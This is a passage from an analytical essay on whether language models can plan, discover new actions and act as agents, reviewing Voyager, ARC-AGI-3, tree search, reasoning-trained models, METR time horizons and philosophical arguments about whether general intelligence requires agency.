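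Each saved program is in effect an option, with conditions for starting, a policy and a point at which it stops. Voyager is good evidence that a language model can find new combinations of actions and reuse them. It is weaker evidence that a model can learn what actions do, because GPT-4's training data already included a great deal about Minecraft, such as what a furnace is for. Wang and colleagues also gave Voyager ready-made commands for jobs such as mining a block, so it started from actions much larger than a key press. Still, Voyager did what Martin had seen no progress on three years earlier, although it did so in a limited world and with a modest scaffold.

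Writing a good skill is harder when nothing tests it. Developers now often give agents "skills", which are written instructions, sometimes with short programs attached, for a kind of job such as filling in a tax form. *SkillsBench* (2026) compared agents with no skills, agents with skills prepared by people, and agents that wrote their own before starting work. The skills prepared by people helped on average, and the self-written ones did not. Like Voyager's programs, self-written skills are new combinations, but Voyager kept a program only after it had worked. Instructions written before the first attempt contain only what the model already believed. *SkillsBench* doesn't show that models can't invent useful procedures, but they seem to need to try them out.

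### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is the best available test of whether a system can learn the effects of unfamiliar actions. It is a collection of small video games, the latest in the series of tests that Chollet began in 2019. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and takes one action per turn. Depending on the game, the actions include up to five keys, an undo button and clicking on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do, what the rules are or how to win, so the player has to work these out by exploring and then plan a way to reach the goal.

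Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and introduces the controls, and the later ones combine the rules in harder ways. The designers left out words, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go", so the games rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry, gravity and the fact that some things pursue goals. A language model therefore can't use most of what it has learned from text.

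The foundation also tried to prevent games from being won by luck or memory. The designers had software press buttons at random for up to a million steps to check that random play could not beat any level after the first. To check that two games were different enough, they looked for a single program that solved both and was at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions combined. If they found one, the games were probably too similar.

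People can solve all of the games, most of them in a few minutes. A system scores well only if it solves them about as efficiently as a person playing for the first time. *Schema* (2026), which presents a method for exploring unknown environments by writing programs that describe them, explains the scoring. Later levels count for more, and the penalty for using more actions than the human baseline is quadratic. For example, if the baseline for a level is 20 actions and a system takes 40, it earns

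(20 / 40)² = 1/4

of the credit. A system that took 200 actions would earn 1 per cent. A very low score can therefore come from clumsy exploration as well as from failing to solve anything. Thinking costs nothing, because the test counts only actions that affect the game.

There are 25 public games, 55 "semi-private" ones for official evaluations and 55 private ones for competitions. The scores below are for the semi-private games.

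| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, best at the March 2026 release | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Standard harness | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness, September 2026 | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness, September 2026 | 99.9% |

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, and its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives those for Astra. Astra finished the games and used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. It wrote the rules of each game as logical statements and developed its own shorthand for them, which looks rather like the backgammon program's invention of the double.

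A harness is the scaffold that connects a model to the game. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward notes the model has selected. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier work. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that these two features tripled the company's scores. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had solved more than the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six with the new settings.

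Memory mattered more to Astra's score than thinking time. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. Working out what a key does helps only if the player still has that information on the next turn. The article also notes that many people, including its own reporters, had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the two models used different harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent to Sol's 7.8, which is still a large improvement, whatever one thinks of the public claims that Astra is AGI.

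Training on similar games may account for part of the improvement. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this happened with the two earlier tests in the series. A developer can have a model generate thousands of similar puzzles, solve them and learn from the solutions. The foundation's evidence is that Google's Gemini 3, given a puzzle as a grid of numbers, used the test's colour code in its reasoning although the prompt never mentioned it. ARC-AGI-3's designers tried to prevent this by making the games differ from one another, and developers cannot see the official set. Training on invented games might still teach a model good habits, such as trying each key once at the start. These habits are useful, and people who have played many video games have them too, but a system that learned them this way may be worse at exploring a situation that does not resemble a game.

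*ARC-AGI-3* reports that in March 2026, language models that did no additional reasoning at test time still did poorly even on the original 2019 puzzles. This suggests Martin was right that scaling up next-token prediction would not be enough. Developers added training in step-by-step reasoning and better memory around the same kind of model. That could be called the separate breakthrough Martin expected or, in Russell's words, existing ideas put together in the right way. Either way, learning the effects of unfamiliar actions took less time than Martin's comparison with language would suggest, at least in small worlds.

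ARC-AGI-3 hardly tests the other two kinds of discovery. Later levels reward players for combining what they have learned, but what they work out in one game need not be useful in the next. The design rules out new means, because each game has a fixed set of at most seven controls, including undo. Outside such games, people often solve a problem by using something nobody had listed as a possible action, and they can't undo many of their mistakes.

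## Planning, and turning a text generator into an agent

Kokotajlo had suggested turning a language model into an agent through tree search or retraining, and Martin expected tree search to work badly. *Developmental Stages of GPTs*, another forum post from 2020, predicted that planning might emerge on its own as models grew. Developers have since tried all three approaches, with very different results.

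### How AlphaZero looks ahead

AlphaZero's neural network takes a board position and returns a probability for each legal move, together with a value between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win). The probabilities are guesses about which moves are worth considering. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the program uses them to simulate many continuations. In each simulation, the program favours moves that have a high probability, have led to good positions so far, and have seldom been tried. When it reaches a new position, the network estimates that position's value, and the program averages the estimate into the score of each move that led there.

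Suppose the network at first rates a capture at +0.6. Three more simulations follow the opponent's replies and reach positions worth −0.5, −0.7 and −0.6 to the player making the capture. The move's score is now

(0.6 − 0.5 − 0.7 − 0.6) / 4 = −0.3

and the program will probably play something else. Looking ahead has corrected a bad guess. Good guesses also save a great deal of work. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second and beat Stockfish, a conventional program that examined 70 million.

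The search improves the network too. AlphaZero plays against itself, and training adjusts the network so that its values move closer to the actual results and its move probabilities closer to the moves the search preferred. The network gradually learns to predict the search's result without running the search. DeepMind (2018) put the training time at about nine hours for chess and 13 days for Go.

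A language model has had no such training. It can estimate how likely an email is to continue in a certain way, but this is different from estimating how likely the email is to get a hospital built. Kokotajlo's comparison with AlphaZero therefore left out the estimate of success, which somebody would have to supply.

Martin had already pointed out that real-world plans are very long and that nobody can list the available actions. AlphaZero also depends on rules that determine exactly which position each move leads to and who has won. But the manager of a hospital project may not know for years whether a decision was good, and even then people may disagree. The manager also cannot take back an email to see what a different one would have led to.

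### Tree search on puzzles

In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) built something very close to Kokotajlo's proposal. They used GPT-4, without training it further, both to suggest the next step and to judge how promising the result was. Their main test was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. For example, one answer for 4, 9, 10 and 13 is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9).

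At each step, GPT-4 suggested operations and judged whether the remaining numbers could still make 24, answering "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The program kept the five best candidates and continued from those. The table gives success rates on 100 fairly hard games.

| Method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 7.3% |
| Written step-by-step reasoning | 3% | 4% |
| Tree search | 19% | 74% |

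About 60 per cent of the step-by-step attempts had failed after the first operation, and GPT-4 could not go back. The search let it keep alternatives open.

These results count against part of Martin's prediction, his doubt that a tree search could make significant use of a language model's intelligence. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were almost equally bad at the game without the search, but with it GPT-4 solved nearly four times as many games as GPT-3.5, so the search was clearly using something that the better model had.

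The game is very small, though. There are six pairs of numbers to start with and six ways to combine each pair, so a player has at most 36 first moves, then 18, then 6:

36 × 18 × 6 = 3,888

An ordinary program could try all of these in a fraction of a second. Martin had made an exception for domains with so few actions and states. Even here, the search took a lot of computation. According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), it visited about 70 positions per puzzle and called the model four times for each, or about 280 calls.

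Yao and colleagues also tried 5 × 5 crosswords, which have far more possibilities. GPT-4 got under 16 per cent of the words right without the search and 60 per cent with it, though even then it completed only 4 of 20 puzzles. When they removed the ability to backtrack, it got only 20 per cent of the words right. GPT-4's judgement was the weak point, as it sometimes rejected a correct grid because it mistook a rare word such as "agend" for a misspelling.

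### Tree search on the web

Tasks on websites are closer to the open-ended tasks Martin had in mind. *WebArena* (2023) introduced 812 tasks on working copies of sites such as a shop, a forum and a software-development platform. People completed 78 per cent of them, and an agent based on GPT-4 completed 14 per cent.

*Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) added a tree search to GPT-4o, a later model. An agent on these sites has only about a dozen kinds of action, such as clicking, scrolling and typing, but it can type anything, so no program can list all the possibilities. At each step, the software got 20 suggestions from GPT-4o and tried up to five different ones, searching at most five actions ahead. GPT-4o also rated each page as success, failure or progress, and the software averaged 20 of these ratings.

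On WebArena, the search raised the success rate from 15.0 to 19.2 per cent. On a companion set of 910 tasks that involve images, the rate rose from 18.9 to 26.4 per cent. People complete 89 per cent of those tasks. The search helped the agent recover from mistakes. One task was to add two kinds of canned fruit from the same brand to a comparison list. Without the search, the agent added one, returned to the homepage and lost track of the task. With the search, it found the other.

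Koh and colleagues tested how much the quality of the judgement mattered on 200 of the tasks with images. The agent completed 24.5 per cent without the search and 37 per cent with GPT-4o as the judge. When the software identified exactly which pages met the goal, the agent completed 43.5 per cent. Better judgement would have helped, but the agent still failed more than half the tasks even with perfect recognition of success. Some tasks needed more than the five actions allowed, and a search can only choose among actions that a person or program has suggested.

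The experiment also relied on undoing actions, which the software did by resetting the website and repeating the earlier steps. Koh and colleagues point out that an agent on a real website could not do this after placing an order.

Changing the model's input seems to have helped more than looking ahead. In *WebOperator*'s (2025) comparison, AgentOccam, whose developers had concentrated on improving that input, scored 45.7 per cent on WebArena with GPT-4 Turbo, more than twice the score of Koh and colleagues' search with GPT-4o. A model that misreads a page will suggest bad actions and misjudge their results, and searching over more actions is an inefficient way to make up for that.

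Martin's prediction fits the web results fairly well. GPT-4o wrote fluently, but as an agent it failed most tasks that people found easy. The test is not exact, because his prediction was about a human-level text generator and GPT-4o was arguably below that level.

### The claim that language models cannot plan

Some researchers thought that no wrapper of this kind would fix the problem. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam et al., 2024) argued that language models retrieve approximate memories of plans instead of working plans out. One of its arguments was that a model spends the same time on every token, even though some problems take far longer than others to solve. A system that answers them all equally quickly, it argued, can't be reasoning its way to the answers.

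Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, made a similar argument in 2024. He wrote that planning requires simulating the future, which a language model's fixed architecture can't do however large the model becomes. A reader replied that this limit applies only to generating a single token, since a model can write out a step, read it back and continue from there. The reply is correct, and it weakens the argument from constant time, because a model can spend longer on a hard problem by writing more. It shows that a language model could plan, but leaves open whether GPT-4 did.

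Kambhampati and colleagues had better evidence from experiments. Their main test was Blocksworld, in which a planner rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. They also used a "mystery" version with the same structure but misleading names for the actions and relations, a change that makes no difference to a conventional planning program. Without a worked example, GPT-4 solved about 35 per cent of 600 ordinary problems but only one of the 600 mystery ones. Across their wider set of tests, about 12 per cent of GPT-4's plans could be carried out and reached the goal.

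They explained the impressive demonstrations of the time by distinguishing knowledge about planning from a plan that works. A language model can list sensible things to do for a wedding, but a working plan also has to deal with interactions between the steps, such as two deliveries that need the same van at noon. Readers who never carry out the plan won't notice the clash.

Kambhampati and colleagues also criticised *Tree of Thoughts* for depending on prompts tailored to each puzzle, and doubted that GPT-4 could check its own work. In their experiments on colouring maps so that neighbouring regions differ, GPT-4 did worse when it criticised its own answers, because it rejected some that were right. *Tree of Thoughts* shows that self-assessment can still guide a search if the judgements are easy enough, as they are when only two small numbers remain. Because GPT-4's judgement helped in some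 cases and did harm in others, it is a poor basis for planning in the open world.

Their alternative was another wrapper, in which a language model proposes plans and separate programs check them and return the errors. This raised the success rate to 82 per cent on some of the Blocksworld problems. But it requires someone to write a reliable checker, and none exists for a hospital project.

### Training models to reason and use tools

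In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. This kind of training usually starts with a language model that has already learned to predict text. The developer gives it problems whose answers a program can check, and the model writes many attempts at each, including its reasoning. The training software then adjusts the parameters to make the successful attempts more likely, so nobody has to write out the right reasoning for the model to copy.

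Developers extend the method to tool use by letting the model include commands in its attempts. The model writes a command, software runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model continues. At the end, a program checks the outcome, for instance by running tests on software the model tried to repair. If the tests pass, the training makes the whole sequence more likely, including any step where the model noticed an error and changed course. Next-token prediction trains a model to continue a text as its author did, whereas training on outcomes gives it something much closer to a goal.

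OpenAI kept the details of o1 secret. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, guessed that it might resemble AlphaGo, with pieces of reasoning in place of moves. If so, AlphaZero was a good precedent for Kokotajlo to choose. He emphasised the search it carries out during a game, but its training, in which a network learns from attempts that worked, may have been more important.

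The new model did much better than conventional language models on the test that Valmeekam and colleagues had been giving them. It solved 97.8 per cent of the ordinary Blocksworld problems, when no conventional model had exceeded 62.6 per cent. It solved 52.8 per cent of the mystery version, and 37.3 per cent when random strings replaced the names.

The o1 model was still unreliable, solving under 24 per cent of 110 larger problems that needed at least 20 steps. When a problem had no solution, o1 recognised this 27 per cent of the time and wrote out a full but useless plan 54 per cent of the time. Running it on a hundred problems cost about $42, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4, while a conventional planner solved every solvable problem in about a quarter of a second each at almost no cost. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) found that adding an external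 checker improved o1's results further.

### Later planning tests

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used much harder problems. They generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains, including Blocksworld, box-pushing puzzles and transport. The largest Blocksworld problem had 477 blocks, compared with at most five in the earlier test. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. The table shows how many of the 360 problems each system solved, first with meaningful names and then with random ones.

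| System | Meaningful names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, best conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

GPT-4.1 lacked the extensive reasoning training of the models listed below it. Corrêa and colleagues think this training probably accounts for the jump from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5. On this evidence, the claim that language models can't plan was roughly right about the models of early 2024 but is wrong about the best models since.

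Gemini's success doesn't seem to be explained by its recognising familiar puzzles under their random names. In its written reasoning, it identified four of the eight domains. With the names replaced, it solved seven fewer problems across those four domains and seven fewer across the other four. If recognition explained its success, it should have lost many more in the domains it failed to recognise.

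GPT-5 found a plan of 1,729 steps in a domain about operating a lift. Such long plans are less impressive than they sound, because they don't necessarily require many difficult decisions. In Blocksworld, for example, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from the bottom, a method that works for any number of blocks. Gemini was also much weaker than the conventional planners in some domains. It solved 16 of the 45 problems about planetary rovers, while the best planner solved 34. The planners had only one processor core and half an hour per problem, far less computation than a large language model uses.

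A scaffold may no longer help the strongest models much on problems like these. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tested models with and without one on PlanBench, the collection that contains Blocksworld. Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97 per cent either way. GPT-5 mini improved from about 77 to 92 per cent with the scaffold, and GPT-5.4 also gained a lot, so it would be too early to discard scaffolds.

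All of these tests state the goal exactly, list the actions and describe what each one does. Go shares these features, which made it suitable for AlphaZero. The tests show that a language model can work out a long sequence of actions, but provide little evidence about situations where the actions are unknown.

### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, runs the model on the same tasks with tools, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time. The 50 per cent time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a success rate of 50 per cent. A model with a five-hour horizon may itself work for only a few minutes on a task that takes a person five hours.

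| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). METR added the value for Anthropic's Mythos Preview to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May. Horizons have doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but about every 89 days since 2024. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a LessWrong post, attributes the faster growth to developers' spending on reinforcement learning. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on computation.

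Forecasts of this measure have been too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee recalls that the older trend implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. By May, METR already had a lower bound of 16 hours.

A success rate of 50 per cent is too low for most jobs. To see how much this matters, suppose the success rate follows the simple curve

p = 1 / (1 + t/h)

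where t is the time the task takes a person and h is the 50 per cent horizon. With GPT-5's horizon of 214 minutes, the model would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 54 minutes and 99 per cent of the time on tasks of about two minutes. METR's fitted curves can be steeper or flatter than this, but the horizon always shrinks considerably when the required reliability goes up.

Most of the tasks involve software, where a program can check the result and the agent can usually try again. Few of the tasks are very long, and METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) described the current set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do almost all of it. METR also cautioned that its June figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust. In March, METR corrected a modelling error, which reduced the values for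 recent models by up to 20 per cent. Even after a 20 per cent reduction, GPT-5's horizon would be about 49 times as long as GPT-4's.

### How the predictions turned out

Martin was too pessimistic about whether search could draw on a model's abilities, but a simple wrapper was not enough. Agents with the search still failed about three-quarters or more of the tasks on websites. Today's agents run inside scaffolds, and good memory helps them greatly, as ARC-AGI-3 showed. But much of the improvement in planning came from changing the model.

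Whether retraining was easy depends on how one measures difficulty. Reinforcement learning was an established method in 2020, and the retrained models still produce text one token at a time, so Kokotajlo was right that the conversion wouldn't require a completely different kind of machine. But o1-preview appeared almost four years after the exchange, whereas OpenAI had taken only two years to get from its first GPT to GPT-3. By that crude measure, Martin's guess that planning would be about as hard as language looks defensible, although companies worked on many other things in those four years.

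Scale alone achieved less than *Developmental Stages of GPTs* suggested it might. The models got better at planning as they grew, but GPT-4.1 still failed nearly all of Corrêa and colleagues' problems. A much larger model trained only to predict text might do better. Nobody has published a clean test of this, because developers now add reasoning training to their strongest models.

Nobody has shown that a language model can plan over several years. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 125 times METR's lower bound for Mythos Preview. Reaching it would take about seven more doublings:

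log2(2,000 / 16) ≈ 7

That is less than two years at the faster rate and almost four at the slower one. The extrapolation assumes that the trend continues far beyond the tasks METR has tested, and that a year of well-defined software work resembles a year of running a project among people who change their minds. Evidence is also lacking because none of these reasoning models has existed long enough to finish a three-year project. The first came out in September 2024.

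### What retraining shows about the original model

The success of retrained models suggests that the text generators of 2020 to 2023 were already agents whose abilities only had to be drawn out, and this is partly true. GPT-4 solved the Game of 24 in only 4 per cent of its step-by-step attempts, but with 100 attempts at each puzzle it solved 49 per cent of the puzzles at least once, so for about half the puzzles the right steps were already among its likely outputs.

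Reinforcement learning needs such occasional successes. If a model solves a problem once in 50 attempts, the chance that a batch of 64 attempts contains at least one success is

1 − 0.98^64 ≈ 0.73

so the training usually has something to reinforce. A network with random parameters would write gibberish every time and learn nothing. Training on text therefore supplied much of what the later agents use, including knowledge of what people do and in what order.

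But a system that occasionally writes a correct plan can't yet plan in the ordinary sense. It also has to choose that plan over the 49 bad ones, and in the count of 100 attempts, the experimenters' checker made that choice. A system that could learn to do something also can't necessarily do it already, just as a first-year medical student who could learn heart surgery can't yet perform it. To find out what the original model could do, an experimenter has to test the original parameters, with the prompts and scaffold that get the best performance from them. The tests of GPT-4 did roughly this, and it planned badly.

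A retrained model has different parameters, so its success doesn't refute Martin's description of the original system. But that success does affect how long developers leave such systems unchanged. OpenAI released o1-preview about eighteen months after GPT-4.

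## Whether general intelligence requires acting

Even if developers can quickly turn a text generator into an agent, whether the original text generator was generally intelligent remains an open question. Martin thought it was not, because he assumed that general intelligence requires planning and discovering new actions, but neither he nor Kokotajlo argued for that assumption. Other writers have argued for and against similar claims. The question is hard partly because "agency" can mean working out what to do, having the means to do it, or starting work without a prompt, and an argument about one of these often doesn't apply to the others.

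### The case for requiring agency

The case has four premises:

1. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals.
2. Planning and finding means are among the most general human abilities, because people need them for almost any goal.
3. A system without them therefore fails at a large class of cognitive tasks.
4. Human-level AI matters largely because it could work independently, which a system that cannot plan could not do.

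Versions of the first premise are common in philosophy and AI research. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* (2026), reads Turing as agreeing with Gilbert Ryle that intelligence consists in producing behaviour well suited to a range of circumstances. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) adopts AI researcher Nils Nilsson's definition of intelligence as the quality that lets something "function appropriately and with foresight in its environment".

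Richard Sutton, one of the inventors of options, went further in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025). He called having a goal "the essence of intelligence" and endorsed John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Sutton argued that a language model learns only what a person would say in a given situation. In his view, predicting tokens isn't a goal because the predictions don't influence which tokens arrive. Without a goal, he argued, no reply is right or wrong, so the model can't learn from how a conversation turns out.

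Patel objected that a model that wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad seems to have the goal of solving the problems. Sutton partly agreed, saying that a model can have the goal of finding a proof in mathematics, but that a system in the physical world has to learn what its actions lead to. His concession may apply beyond mathematics, since developers now train models on outcomes in other fields too, such as repairing software. It doesn't apply to the text generator of 2020, which had only learned to predict.

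Commenters on the LessWrong post *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* raised two objections. The first was that bacteria have goals, since they seek food and avoid hazards, but they aren't intelligent. Sutton could accept this, since it shows only that having a goal is not enough. The second, better objection was that the goals need not be the system's own, because an intelligent servant is conceivable. McCarthy's definition supports this objection. A servant who can do whatever an employer asks has the ability to achieve goals, and the "computational part" of that ability is the thinking, which excludes muscles, tools and permission.

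Sutton had written a note on the definition in 2016. According to Andy Matuschak's summary, *Rich Sutton*, the note borrows Daniel Dennett's idea that a system has a goal when an observer finds it useful to understand the system that way. By that test, a chatbot arguably has a goal while it answers a question. The first premise is therefore a good reason to require that a system can work out how to achieve goals, but not that it choose the goals or carry anything out.

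The second premise is easier to defend for planning than for finding new means. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) treats planning as a form of reasoning about which series of steps would succeed best. A doctor reasons this way about the order of treatments, and a novelist does so to work out how a character could rob a bank, without intending to carry out the plan. A system that reasoned well about everything except sequences of actions would lack a large part of the ability to reason.

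*A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) defines intelligence as requiring learning, self-monitoring and "adaptation", which includes expanding what the system can do. It says current AI typically lacks adaptation because designers fix the possible actions in advance. Voyager, which wrote and stored its own Minecraft programs, is at least a partial exception. Its basic commands stayed the same, but people also learn new skills with the same muscles. Defining intelligence this way doesn't show that the requirements are right, though, and someone who only ever used familiar methods might be unimaginative but still intelligent.

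Sutton told Patel that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, and that language was "just a small veneer". But if squirrels have most of what acting requires, acting can't explain why human intelligence is so general. Patel had just pointed out that no animal can go to the moon or make semiconductors. Both took plans lasting years and new methods, so the second premise has to be about a kind of planning that squirrels lack.

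Benjamin Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* (2026) gives everyday examples of the tasks in the third premise. Todd wrote that in early 2026 the best models were still worse than almost everyone at managing anything that took more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom. They also did badly at running a vending machine when someone was trying to scam them. Models have improved since, but a system that couldn't plan at all would fail at many equally ordinary jobs.

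A single weakness doesn't necessarily keep a system from being generally intelligent, but an inability to plan affects an unusually wide range of tasks. Unlike someone who can't do calculus, someone who can't plan fails at some part of nearly every profession.

Amnesia is a harder case. Severe amnesia would make it very hard to run a three-year project, but a commenter under Philosophy Bear's *Language models are nearly AGIs but we don’t notice it*, a LessWrong post from around the end of 2022, suggested that someone with amnesia probably remains generally intelligent. Another reader made a similar point on Daily Nous about Korsakoff's syndrome, a disorder that damages memory. Martin had compared his own machine to an amnesiac, but forgetting a plan is different from being unable to make one. A notebook helps someone who forgets the next step, but does little for someone who could never work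 out the order of the steps.

The fourth premise is Todd's explanation of why people draw the line at the human level. AI with narrower abilities remains a tool that makes people more productive. AI that could do almost everything a person can "could act as an independent agent", which would make it more like an addition to the workforce, or even a new species. Todd thinks this could lead to explosive economic growth or people losing control of their future.

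Todd's argument is about which concept of AGI is worth having. Importance and intelligence are different things in the ordinary sense of "intelligence", since electricity was enormously important and isn't intelligent. But AGI is a technical term, and people are entitled to define it by the threshold they care about.

Todd's reasoning also supports requiring less than full independence, because "could act" describes an ability. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. At the lowest of their five levels, an agent asked to research the economic effects of AI may be able to plan the work but leaves the planning to the user. If such an agent could plan and were good enough at everything else, Todd's reasoning would already make it an AGI, since its developer could let it do the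 planning.

Todd also answers people who say that the raw intelligence is already there and only needs the right scaffold. He thinks some of the gaps are in raw skill. He adds that even if they aren't, building the scaffold is a big part of the challenge, and we don't have AGI until somebody builds it. This second argument is reasonable if "AGI" means a whole working system, but someone who uses the term for the model alone won't accept it.

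### The case against requiring agency

Opponents of the requirement can argue from three premises:

1. General intelligence is a matter of how wide a range of problems a system can solve.
2. A system that waits for someone to ask can solve just as many problems as one that starts unprompted.
3. Losing the means to act does not make anyone less intelligent.

It would follow that a system that never starts anything, and never carries anything out, can still be generally intelligent.

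Agüera y Arcas and Norvig gave an early version of the first premise in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023). They contrasted language models with programs such as MYCIN, which in the 1970s diagnosed bacterial infections, recommended treatments and did nothing else. They wrote that a narrow system performs only the tasks its engineers had in mind, while a language model can attempt almost anything a user can describe. They claimed that the best models were competent at nearly any information task that people can do, express in ordinary language and measure. Limiting the claim to measurable tasks excludes much of what is in dispute, because nobody can fully measure the success of a ten-year plan until the ten years have passed.

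Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought agency needed "more careful consideration" because a language model can write prompts for itself. They also called models that could reliably plan and run a whole online business "likely imminent", which implies that the models of 2023 couldn't. So they were willing to call a system AGI before it could plan reliably, and their disagreement with Martin on this point was about more than the meaning of autonomy.

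Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, of UC San Diego, defended the other two premises in a comment in *Nature* in February 2026. (Leon Bergen is not the Bergen who ran Turing tests with Jones.) They used a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, and concluded that current language models have it. According to Erika Johnson of UC San Diego, they sorted the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is adequate conversation, and the next is expert work, such as winning olympiad gold medals and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people achieve. They judged that the best models had reached the lower two.

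Chen and colleagues replied to the objection that language models lack autonomy. They accepted that the models do not form independent goals or act unprompted, and that even coding agents typically start only when a user gives them a task. "But intelligence does not require autonomy", they wrote. They compared a language model to the Oracle of Delphi, "understood as a system that produces accurate answers only when queried". People happen to have both intelligence and autonomy, but Chen and colleagues warned against confusing the two, and said that autonomy matters for moral responsibility. Daily Nous readers quoted and debated this reply.

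Will Conner, one of the readers, thought this argument was much too hasty. He proposed that a generally intelligent system must be able to transfer knowledge between domains, form new goals in novel situations, and pursue those goals adaptively. The oracle is not a counterexample to his proposal, because one can accept that the oracle is intelligent but deny that it is *generally* intelligent.

Conner is right that the example can't settle the matter by itself, but his proposal is ambiguous. If "new goals" means intermediate goals, such as finding another supplier when the first goes bankrupt, a good oracle can include them in its answers. If it means ultimate goals, the proposal implies that a servant who can solve any problem an employer brings, but never wants anything for themselves, is not generally intelligent. It is hard to see why lacking such wants would make the servant less intelligent.

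Chen and colleagues argued that intelligence doesn't require a body, giving as examples an alien that communicates by radio, a brain in a vat, and the physicist Stephen Hawking, who interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Conner replied that Hawking had a body and acted autonomously, with technical help. This reply doesn't apply to Bengio and colleagues' example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but cannot move. Such a person may be very intelligent but has no "affordances", Bengio and colleagues' term for the actions available to an agent.

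The example establishes the third premise because paralysis takes away the ability to carry out a plan, but not the ability to make one. A person who cannot move can still plan a garden in detail. Martin's text generator has the opposite problem, since it can send any message but cannot work out which messages would get the garden planted.

A person with locked-in syndrome also spent years acting in the world before falling ill. The example therefore shows that people can keep their intelligence without acting, but not whether anything can acquire it that way. Sutton thinks learning has to come from trying things and seeing what happens. *Elephants Don't Write Sonnets*, from a robotics group at Brown University, argues that language without a body is not a sufficient test of intelligence, and compares language models to "calculators" for words. These are serious doubts about how far training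 on text can go, but only testing what the resulting systems can do will settle them.

Daniel Story, another Daily Nous commenter, noticed that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, yet call it anthropocentric to include tasks that involve the body. By their own definition, Story pointed out, the alien on the radio might be intelligent without having AGI. Planning fits their definition even better than bodily skill does, because a task like organising a contractor by email is cognitive, most adults can do it, and it takes little physical skill.

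### The Helen Keller test

Philosophy Bear used a similar argument against definitions that require sight or hearing. The post describes an imaginary machine called Great Palm, which combines GPT-3's fluency with the question-answering ability of PaLM-540B, a large Google model. Philosophy Bear argued that Great Palm would be an AGI if it could also keep learning from what it read. One objection is that such a machine couldn't tell an apple from a banana. Philosophy Bear replied that Helen Keller, the deaf and blind author and activist, was obviously generally intelligent, so any definition that excludes her must be wrong.

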